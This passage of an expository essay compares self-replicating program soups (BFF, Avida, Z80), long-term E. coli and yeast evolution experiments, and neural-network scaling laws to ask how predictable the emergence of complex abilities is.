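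A takeover looks almost vertical on a chart of 16,000 epochs, and the group calls it a state transition. Ordinary copying is enough to explain the steepness, since a replicator that doubled in number every epoch would fill the soup in 17 epochs. When the group let programs interact only with near neighbours on a grid, replicators spread as a slowly advancing front. Higher mutation rates made takeovers happen sooner, but the paper reports no critical rate at which the soup changes state, so the takeover doesn't yet qualify as a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

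Replicators often fail to spread. When the group placed one working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Half the time, the replicator is the second tape in its pair, so the other program runs first and may destroy it.

Surprisingly, takeovers were about as frequent as before when the group removed mutation. When it also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, takeovers occurred in roughly half the runs. The group concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, and only rarely from a lucky starting tape or mutation.

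### Easy languages and hard ones

The same procedure gives very different results in other languages. In a small version of the language Forth, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. This version has a command that can copy itself onto the other tape, so its shortest replicator is one byte long. Programs that copy whole tapes soon develop from it.

SUBLEQ is a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. In principle, it can compute anything. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the group managed to write takes 60 bytes. They then designed a variant in which a replicator needs only 25 bytes. A replicator planted in a soup of programs in either language often took over quickly, but none ever arose from a random start. After billions of executions the soup was still almost uniformly random.

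A rough calculation suggests why. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding a particular 25-byte sequence by uniform sampling takes about 256^25 tries, or 10^60. A computer that had made a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26. However, this estimate is for only one sequence. Many others may copy themselves equally well, and nobody has counted them.

### How misleading the one-target calculation can be

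An older system, Avida, shows how far off such a calculation can be. It descends from Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. In Tierra, simple programs run in a shared memory and copy themselves into free space, and Ray saw parasites evolve that used their neighbours' copying code. *Computational Life* also describes Coreworld, a system from the same period in which copiers only two instructions long often took over from a random start. A more complex, hand-written copier died out in Coreworld because its own copying caused mutations.

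Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. They gave programs extra processor time for completing tasks such as adding two numbers (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Researchers started both Tierra and Avida with a hand-written self-copying program. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports that Avida's designers had assumed self-copying programs were too rare to find at random.

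The one-target calculation seemed to support them. Avida has 26 instructions and the standard hand-written copier is 15 instructions long, so there are 26^15, or about 1.7 × 10^21, programs of that length. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find the hand-written one. But Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of this length in *From Entropy to Information* (2015) and found 58 different copiers. That is one in 17 million, about 10^14 times as many as the calculation implied. Copiers are this common because most positions in a working program can hold almost any instruction. Adami and LaBar estimated that a copier needs about as much information as five fully specified instructions.

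If the SUBLEQ calculation overestimated the number of tries by the same factor, the search would still take 10^46 tries. But there is no reason to expect the same factor, and the real one could be much larger.

For very short Avida programs, complete counts of those that copy themselves have replaced estimates. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 that copy themselves, or one in about 230 million. They found none with seven instructions. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports 36,171 among all 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions, or one in 150 million.

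The odds improve greatly if some instructions are more common than others. Adami and LaBar measured how often each instruction occurred in their 58 copiers, then generated another billion programs with those frequencies. They found 14,495 copiers, 250 times as many. The method only works once some copiers have been found, because the frequencies come from them. But chemical raw materials also form at unequal rates, and Adami and LaBar point out that this imbalance could help in some places and hinder in others.

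A soup's own activity can also change how common each instruction is. Amoeba is a system similar to Tierra that starts from random instructions. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017), Greenbaum and Pargellis saw some of its instructions become more common, then short sequences of them spread through memory, and finally some of those sequences combine into copiers. Amoeba's designers also underestimated their system. They chose its instructions so that a copier would need nine essential ones, but *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. Neighbours in these colonies shared the pointers that determine which instruction runs next, so each needed fewer instructions of its own.

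### Appearance and takeover

High-order entropy reveals a replicator only if it takes over, not if it soon dies out, so the 2024 experiment couldn't determine how hard replicators are to find. In July 2026 members of the same group, including Agüera y Arcas, published a reanalysis that separates a replicator's appearance from its takeover. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs one at a time. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and continues for five rounds. It does this in several independent chains, and a program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved consistently.

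They then compared the soup with simpler searches in which programs never interact. Some generated a new tape for every test, and others changed about 1% of each tape's bytes between tests.

| Search | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs (average to the first replicator) | 5 million |
| New tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New tapes, with byte frequencies taken from a soup shortly before takeover | 1.7 million |
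| New tapes, half commands and half inert bytes on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |
| 1% of bytes changed per test, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| 1% of bytes changed per test, with the frequencies that gave 94,000 | 990,000 |

Even the uniform search could plausibly succeed. Its odds of one in 29 million are not much lower than the odds of guessing three particular bytes, whereas the SUBLEQ calculation required guessing 25.

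The soup needed about a sixth as many tests as uniform sampling, but random tapes with the soup's own byte frequencies needed only a third as many tests as the soup. This suggests that interaction helps the search mainly by making useful bytes more common. Random tapes of half commands and half inert bytes do better still, because a minimal copying loop in this version of BFF takes four bytes and each of these tapes has about 32 commands instead of two or three.

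Using that recipe requires knowing which bytes are commands, though, and a prebiotic mixture contains no equivalent of that knowledge. Without it, gradual mutation did about 90 times worse than the soup. Part of that gap comes from how the group counted tests. When only 1% of bytes change, about half the tapes go through a round unchanged, but each of them still counts as another test. Knierim and colleagues claim only that "distributionally tuned" mutation matches interaction.

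The new results weaken the 2024 claim about interaction but do not refute it. The runs without mutation still show that interaction alone can produce replicators, since nothing else in those runs changed any bytes. But the new results contradict the idea that interaction is especially good at finding replicators. Knierim and colleagues now say that it "is not an unusually powerful search operator". Interaction is still necessary for replicators to take over, because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another.

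They also tested whether replicators have to be built by merging, the process that Agüera y Arcas thinks gives evolution its direction. They tracked each time the soup copied together bytes it had not copied together before, and cancelled interactions that would take these mergers beyond a set depth. Replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay under strict limits, but they didn't take over. The first replicator in BFF can therefore appear without repeated merging.

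The two papers used different main versions of BFF. The version in the 2026 paper has only one copying command, which automatically moves the reading head after each copy. Its soup needed 2.5 million interactions on average to produce a replicator. In a soup as large as the 2024 one, that would take about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 runs had no takeover in 16,000 epochs. Replicators that died out early can explain only part of the difference, because if about one in five takes over, as in the planting experiment, a handful should be enough for a takeover. Either the new replicators are much more fragile than the planted one, or a small change to the language made them far easier to find. Knierim and colleagues report very similar results for several versions in their comparison of search methods, but that comparison is about which method is faster and doesn't show how long any one version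 takes.

How often replicators appear also affects what happens afterwards. The 914 replicators that C G and colleagues found in Avida use two methods of copying, and no single mutation leads from one method to the other. When each replicator evolved in its own population, only the more common type, about three quarters of the total, gained any new abilities, which were simple logical operations on pairs of numbers. The researchers then ran 200 contests in which all 914 competed in the same population. Three replicators won 131 of them.

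If copiers appear rarely, the first one spreads without competitors, and the future depends on which type it happens to be. If they appear often compared with the time one needs to take over, they compete, and much the same types win each time. Defenders of contingency and defenders of predictability could therefore both be right about Avida, at different rates of appearance, but nobody knows the rate for the origin of life on Earth.

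### From copying to solving problems

In the BFF soups, copying is the only ability that benefits a program. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) made calculating polynomials beneficial too. They used the instruction set of the Z80, a commercial microprocessor from the 1970s, and 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids, or niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial.

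Before a program interacts with another, the computer tests it on three whole numbers between 0 and 15. A program that gets all three right is up to about three times as likely to interact as one that fails. To spread, the program must also copy itself during the interaction. Over a million epochs, programs that could both pass the test and copy themselves appeared and came to dominate many of the niches.

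As the first successful replicators spread, the number of tasks solved fell. These replicators consisted of one pair of instructions repeated along the entire tape, each pair copying two bytes, which left no room for arithmetic. Replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later displaced them. These can be as short as four bytes, and they survive mutation better. With 28 bytes free, programs could both copy themselves and calculate, and the number of tasks solved rose again.

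This succession was consistent enough to show clearly in the average of 100 runs, and it also happened without any tasks, though more slowly. When the group disabled LDIR and the instructions most similar to it, a longer copying loop built around another instruction took over, but much more slowly. The trend towards compact and robust copiers therefore looks predictable, but which copier takes over depends on the instructions the chip's engineers gave it.

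Programs needed to build on solutions to easier tasks to solve the harder ones. Cicala and colleagues tested this by giving each polynomial a separate population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a niche holds. These isolated populations consistently failed on the hard tasks and solved at most 15 of the simplest. Linked niches did far better with the same 524,288 programs divided among them. In the linked niches, 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, so a program that had evolved to solve one polynomial could reach a niche with a harder one and evolve further there. When the niches exchanged no programs, none got beyond first-degree polynomials, such as 2n. Performance on the harder polynomials also fell when the exchange rate was raised to 50%.

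The group also tried giving partial credit by letting programs interact more often if their answers were numerically closer to the right ones, but this made no significant difference. Valiant's theory explains why evolution may not reach a target that gives no credit for partial success. This experiment shows that some kinds of partial credit don't help either. A program that outputs 100 when the answer is 101 is numerically very close, yet its code may be nothing like the code that calculates the polynomial. For selection to make progress, the reward has to increase along changes that mutation can make.

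It also isn't obvious which tasks make good stepping stones. Cicala and colleagues traced the ancestry of successful programs in 2,000 runs and found that certain niches regularly supplied material to others. Their records show which solved niche last supplied material to a lineage, which may not be where the crucial code came from. The researchers then trained whole populations on one task after another. A sequence that seemed natural (n, n², n³ and so on) worked poorly. A sequence based on the ancestry records, which began with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n, did much better on quadratic and cubic tasks. The useful order was regular enough to recognise afterwards, but the researchers found it by observing earlier runs.

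Populations solved more of the hard mathematical tasks when the group copied programs automatically and exactly instead of requiring them to evolve self-copying. With automatic copying, the path to a solution was also more predictable. In most runs, populations reached a given task from the same source niche, whereas self-copying populations took more varied routes.

### What the choice of language decides

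Agüera y Arcas's slogan, that life is what happens where computation is possible, is too strong. SUBLEQ can compute anything and contains replicators, yet none arose. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, proved that a system can perform any computation and still support no replicators, apart from trivial copying. Their example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed local rule. Small computing heads move along the row and mark the cells they visit. A head stops permanently if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, but no head can pass information to another, so nothing can build a working copy of itself.

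The example is contrived, and Cotler and colleagues also proved a result that favours Agüera y Arcas. They showed that any automaton that can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, while keeping neighbouring parts together, can support replicators. But replicators may still not appear even where they are possible, as with SUBLEQ.

Avida's designers thought a self-copying program was too unlikely to arise at random, and the engineers of the Z80 and the Intel 8080, another processor in which replicators arose, were not thinking about artificial life. It would therefore be unfair to say that experimenters simply designed their languages to produce replicators. But the engineers did want to make moving data easy, which also makes it easier for a program to copy itself. In the 8080 experiment, the replicators were just two bytes repeated over and over. The results so far fit the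 rule that replicators arise readily where a few common commands can copy a program, and may never arise where copying takes a long, exact sequence. *Computational Life* suggests that the length of the shortest replicator is critical but probably not the only factor, and no theory yet predicts whether replicators will arise in a new language.

Chemistry may or may not resemble the easy languages, but it differs from all of them in an important respect, how instructions are read. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the BFF soup has a fixed interpreter, so programs can rewrite each other but can never change what a command does. In living cells, genes encode much of the machinery that reads genes, so that machinery had to evolve as well.

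None of these experiments produced anything close to intelligence in the ordinary sense. The most capable programs calculate polynomials for sixteen possible inputs, and Cicala and colleagues chose the tasks, the rewards and the links between niches. The nearest thing to perception appeared when they penalised programs for running too long during the test. The test places its input in a part of the processor that always holds zero during interactions. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check that value and stop early only when it wasn't zero, which saved time in the test without interrupting their copying. These programs used information about their surroundings, which might count as a trace of intelligence on Agüera y Arcas's broad definition. But they do not learn from experience, and 32 bytes leave little room for code that could. With 64 niches, some programs reached sixth-degree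 polynomials, but nobody has yet shown whether longer programs would keep improving or stall at the next task that has no easier task leading up to it.

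## Laboratory evolution run many times over

Rerunning a soup of programs takes only computer time, but biologists long assumed that nobody could rerun the evolution of living things. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some point in the distant past, and letting it play again. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. He regretted that the experiment was impossible.

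Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, the replay starts from the same conditions, and only chance can change the outcome. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly. A deterministic process would give the same result every time in the first experiment but could still end very differently in the second.

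Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, thinks replaying evolution would produce much the same results. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar solutions in separate lineages, in which he includes intelligence in birds and mammals. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) gives examples even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of cells without a nucleus, separately evolved a motor that turns a whip-like tail, and both groups include species adapted to extreme heat and to very salty water.

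A list of convergences shows that selection can bring separate lineages to the same solution, but not how often it does, because the list leaves out lineages that evolved differently. For example, woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses a finger. Losos said in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that convergence and its absence are both common in nature, and that there is little use in listing more examples of either. Experiments with replicate populations can measure how often lineages converge. Conway Morris's own paper recommends using bacteria, since they reproduce quickly and frozen samples can provide a complete fossil record.

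### Twelve populations and one curve

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh broth, where the supply of glucose limits growth. The bacteria double about 6.6 times to regain their numbers, which gives roughly 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can later grow descendants and ancestors in the same flask and compare them. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of their growth rates, so at a fitness of 1.7 the descendants double 17 times while the ancestors double ten times.

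Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted a power law to the mean fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations in 2013. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fit as

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The added 1 makes fitness equal 1 at the start. Once t is in the thousands, each doubling of t raises fitness by about 7%. The rival formula was a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which levels off at about 1.70.

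| Generations | Fitness by the power law | Fitness by the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

The two curves stay close together for a long time, so prediction is the better test. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both formulas only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were always too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations and found that mean fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%, so the power law was much closer, though probably still a little low. Nobody has tested anything like the million-generation figure, but it is physically possible,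 since some bacteria already grow that fast in ideal conditions.

Wiser and colleagues explained the curve by two effects. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so lineages with different useful mutations compete and drive one another out. A useful mutation also tends to help an already fit bacterium less than an unfit one, a pattern known as diminishing returns. Differentiating the formula shows how severe the slowdown is:

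dw/dt = 0.00049 × w^(−9.5)

A population 50% fitter than the ancestor therefore improves at only about 2% of the ancestor's rate. The model behind the formula also predicted that populations with higher mutation rates would gain fitness faster, and they did. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) also reported diminishing returns in another species, a fission yeast, and a similar power-law model predicted the course of adaptation in several species.

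The curve is smooth only over long periods. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), fitness rose in steps for roughly the first 2,000 generations because single mutations had large effects.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, caution that the trend might depend on how researchers define fitness. If evolved bacteria make fewer cells from the same food, their advantage per generation can keep rising after their advantage per daily cycle has stopped rising. In Lenski's data, the two measures give the same long-term trend, but they rank the 12 populations differently at almost every time point and give different populations as the fittest overall.

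### One population in twelve

The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot grow on when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. For about 31,000 generations, none of the 12 populations used the citrate. Then a mutant that grew weakly on it appeared in one population. Soon after generation 33,000, stronger citrate users multiplied and that population became several times larger. The other 11 populations have not evolved the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present.

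The fitness formula did not predict this, much as the loss formula for language models does not predict particular abilities. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate population out of their 2015 test because the standard competition does not work for bacteria with a second food supply, so the successful forecast covered only populations that had not evolved to use citrate.

The long wait had two plausible explanations. Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had happened to accumulate. To test these, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted the population from frozen samples taken at different points in its history and let it evolve again, thousands of times in all. If one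 rare mutation were enough, early and late restarts should have succeeded equally often. But citrate use evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later.

Zachary Blount's dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among another 9 trillion descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations. If one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion had been a citrate user, the first test would have had about a 95% chance of finding one. Later bacteria did produce citrate users, but the mutation remained very rare even among them.

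*E. coli* already has a gene for CitT, a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is silent when oxygen is present. Genome sequencing showed that a stretch of DNA had been duplicated, putting one copy of the gene under the control of a switch that is active in oxygen. Extra copies of this arrangement strengthened the trait. CitT takes in citrate only by exporting other compounds, such as succinate, and a further mutation increased production of a second transporter, DctA, which recovers them.

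Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the duplication had been useless earlier. They found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more beneficial at that stage that a weak citrate user could not have competed. Those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, apparently because some of them adapted the bacteria to acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. By then mutations with large benefits had become rare, and the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve. The diminishing returns that make average fitness predictable therefore also helped citrate use evolve, an event that could not have been predicted from average fitness.

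### The same trait within weeks

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich at the University of Idaho reported isolating 46 independent citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*. They grew the bacteria in media where citrate was the main or only food. The first mutants appeared after as few as 12 generations, and stronger forms followed within 100. They concluded that the trait was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the experimental conditions.

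Blount, Lenski and Losos accept that the mutants evolved but reply that finding them took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". In Lenski's flasks, bacteria competed for glucose every day, and a bacterium slightly better at using it could displace one that had just begun to use citrate.

Blount and colleagues kept the environment constant in their replays and varied only the bacteria's history, while the Idaho group changed the environment. Both changes affected the outcome. The 2016 result shows that *E. coli* is not intrinsically unable to evolve citrate use and doesn't always need tens of thousands of generations to do so. But it doesn't refute the finding that, in Lenski's broth, the chance of evolving citrate use depended on what had evolved before.

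History also mattered in the Idaho experiments. Strains without the gene for CitT produced no citrate users, so fast evolution depended on a transporter that *E. coli* had inherited. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, add that, unlike the laboratory strain K-12, the B strain from which Lenski's populations descend needs a mutation affecting DctA.

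In the argument about intelligence, uniqueness alone is weak evidence of difficulty, because an innovation that appears once in a very long record may still evolve easily under another kind of selection. But the Idaho researchers knew which trait they wanted and built an environment that rewarded it, and natural environments aren't designed to favor a chosen trait.

### When history wears off

Citrate use is an unusual case. The 2018 review surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and found that replicate populations often respond alike, especially in overall fitness. They differ more in physical traits and most in their genes. In Lenski's populations, useful mutations often occurred in the same genes but were seldom identical.

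In one experiment, the effect of the populations' different histories on fitness nearly disappeared. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied a great deal at first but was almost the same after another 1,000 generations, even though each population still carried its own set of mutations.

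*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that history matters because mutations interact. If every mutation had the same effect regardless of the mutations before it, earlier changes could not make later ones more or less useful. Diminishing returns is also an interaction between mutations, but it makes populations more alike. Under pure diminishing returns, the next mutation's benefit depends only on how fit the organism already is, so populations that lag behind improve faster and catch up. The citrate mutation instead depended on which particular changes had come before, and general fitness could not have substituted for them.

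This suggests, roughly, that quantities to which many interchangeable mutations contribute, such as growth rate, should follow regular curves, while traits that need a particular set of parts should not. But even growth does not always evolve the same way. Researchers saw two starkly different responses among five populations of algae that evolved in extra carbon dioxide. Blount and colleagues also conclude that selection overcomes history less easily when populations have been separate for longer or have lived in environments that differed more. This makes it harder to extrapolate from sister flasks to life on separate planets.

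### From single cells to clusters

Multicellularity evolves easily in yeast, even though it seems a better candidate for a unique event than citrate use. Researchers let each culture stand for a few minutes every day and transfer only the cells that have sunk to the bottom. Clumps of cells sink faster than single cells, so this selects for larger clumps. Baker's yeast can form clusters in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (2015). A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* is enough, because daughter cells then stay attached to their mothers and form a cluster that branches like a snowflake.

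A related yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, did the same, although about 100 million years of evolution separate it from baker's yeast. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (2017) reports clusters in all ten populations within about 70 generations. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution* (2024) found *ACE2* mutations in every *K. lactis* lineage, whereas mutations in baker's yeast affected a wider range of genes. Clusters probably evolve so reliably partly because a great many different mutations can disable *ACE2*, while the citrate trait needed a working gene to land beside a suitable switch.

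Snowflake clusters also reproduce without any new mechanism. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch snaps off. Each branch grew from a single cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically. They have little to gain by competing with one another, so selection can act on whole clusters.

Evolving clusters big enough to see was much harder. It took 400 to 600 daily transfers, and the resulting clusters were 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestor. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023) attributes this to three changes. The cells packed less densely, the bonds between them became larger and stronger, and the branches became entangled, so that breaking a cluster meant breaking many bonds at once. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported in 2023 that visible clusters evolved in all five populations that lived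 without using oxygen. Conditions mattered here too. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021) had found in an earlier experiment that moderate amounts of oxygen limited cluster size.

Yeast that clumps through sticky cell surfaces reached visible size far more easily, since it only had to become stickier. But such clumps can mix unrelated cells, and many biologists think clusters grown from one cell are a better foundation for complex bodies. A search that takes the quickest route to large size may therefore produce the less promising kind of multicellularity.

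Selection for sinking is artificial, and according to the oxygen study it isn't meant to imitate any particular natural environment. Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) used a more natural pressure in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, keeping the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* with a predator that filters small cells out of the water. Within about 750 generations, two of five populations evolved multicellular structures that did not appear in the controls. *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation* (Boyd, Rosenzweig and Herron, 2018) notes that the new form is heritable and that this alga has never had a multicellular ancestor, so it was not reviving an old ability.

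When an experiment has only a few populations, chance can strongly affect the results. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for the probability that one such population makes the change in an experiment of the same length.

| Change | Populations that made it | Plausible chance per population |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher fitness in *E. coli* | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Clusters in *K. lactis*, selected for sinking | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
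| Visible clusters in baker's yeast, without oxygen | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Multicellular structures in algae, with predators | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |
| Citrate use in *E. coli*, in Lenski's broth | 1 of 12 | 0.2–38% |

The algae could innovate anywhere from rarely to very reliably, and a longer experiment might have raised their count. The difference between the yeast clusters and citrate use is too large for small samples to explain. In the yeast, a single common kind of mutation brought an immediate advantage under the selection applied, whereas in *E. coli*, citrate use brought a benefit only after other mutations had prepared the cell and stronger competitors had stopped appearing. Nobody can yet place the evolution of a brain in this table, because no animal with a nervous system breeds fast enough for a laboratory experiment to cover tens of thousands of generations.

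## Scaling laws in neural networks and abilities that appear with size

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of a brain, but they can train the same kind of neural network at many sizes. In language models, the average loss falls so regularly as size increases that researchers can often forecast it for a model several times larger than any they have trained. They have been much less successful at forecasting the larger model's abilities.

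### Loss as a function of size and data

The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. The second term is the cost of having a limited model and the third the cost of having limited text. Researchers estimate the five constants, E, A, B, α and β, by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

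In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss follows power laws in model size, data and computing power. Their exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. They advised using most of any extra computing power to train a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. They applied this rule to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's left some parameters out of its count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's advice holds up under various changes to the method.

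Hoffmann's formula contained a mistake. The group had used three methods to find the best balance of size and data. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got about 20, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as his group later confirmed, and rounding in the published constants made the errors worse. The reported confidence intervals should have raised concern, because intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

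The two fits, with Hoffmann's constants before rounding, are

Hoffmann: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 7 × 10^10 parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens (D). In the corrected formula, N^0.3478 is about 5,900, so the size term is 482/5,900, or 0.082. D^0.3658 is about 27,700, so the data term is 0.075. Adding the formula's constant term gives a predicted loss of 1.97, about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.0175, and doubling the tokens would lower it by 0.0168. Both changes require the same extra computing power, so they are about equally good uses of it.

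| Model | Loss by Hoffmann's fit | Loss by the corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Ten times as many of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For a model the size of Chinchilla, the two fits predict losses that differ by less than 3%. But with a hundred times the computation, Hoffmann's fit predicts a loss slightly below the minimum that the corrected fit allows for any model. Both use the same formula and nearly the same data, so fits that match existing models well can still give quite different predictions for much larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a modified one on a large set of trained models. Both matched the data almost perfectly, but their errors were several times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it.

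### Two explanations of the power law

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explained the exponent by the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Pictures of one face that differ only in angle and brightness vary in two ways, however many pixels they contain. Suppose a network in effect divides a space of d dimensions into N small regions and fits a flat patch to the target in each. The width of a region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat patch on a smooth target grows as the square of the width, and the loss above its minimum grows as the square of the error, so

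L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

In d dimensions, halving the width of every region divides the reducible loss by 16 but requires 2^d times as many regions. That is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. On this account, loss falls slowly because language varies in many ways.

The number of dimensions is hard to determine. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53, while the 0.348 in the corrected Hoffmann fit implies 11 or 12, mainly because Kaplan's formula has no term for irreducible loss. Testing the explanation on language therefore requires an independent measurement of the dimension as well as a fitted exponent.

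Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a different assumption. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a method for adding numbers, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. If the quantum ranked k is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a network that has learned the first n still does badly in the cases that need the rest:

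L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) for all k above n, which is approximately proportional to n^(−α)

If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows a power law in model size. Each new quantum causes a sudden improvement in the few cases that need it. The average over all cases looks smooth because it combines many such improvements, most of them tiny.

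Michaud and colleagues built a task that works this way from 500 parity problems, the kind that Valiant proved natural selection can't find when many conditions are involved. Each problem depends on three of 100 bits, and their frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. On any single problem, small networks failed and networks above a certain size succeeded, with few results in between, yet the average loss across problems fell along a power law.

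Real language models fit the theory less clearly. Michaud and colleagues examined seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters, and tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. The loss dropped suddenly for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but that assumption makes the theory hard to refute, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

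They then tried to count quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest model would adjust to predict them better. One group, for example, contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model-size exponent of 0.348 would predict −1.35, which also falls within that margin.

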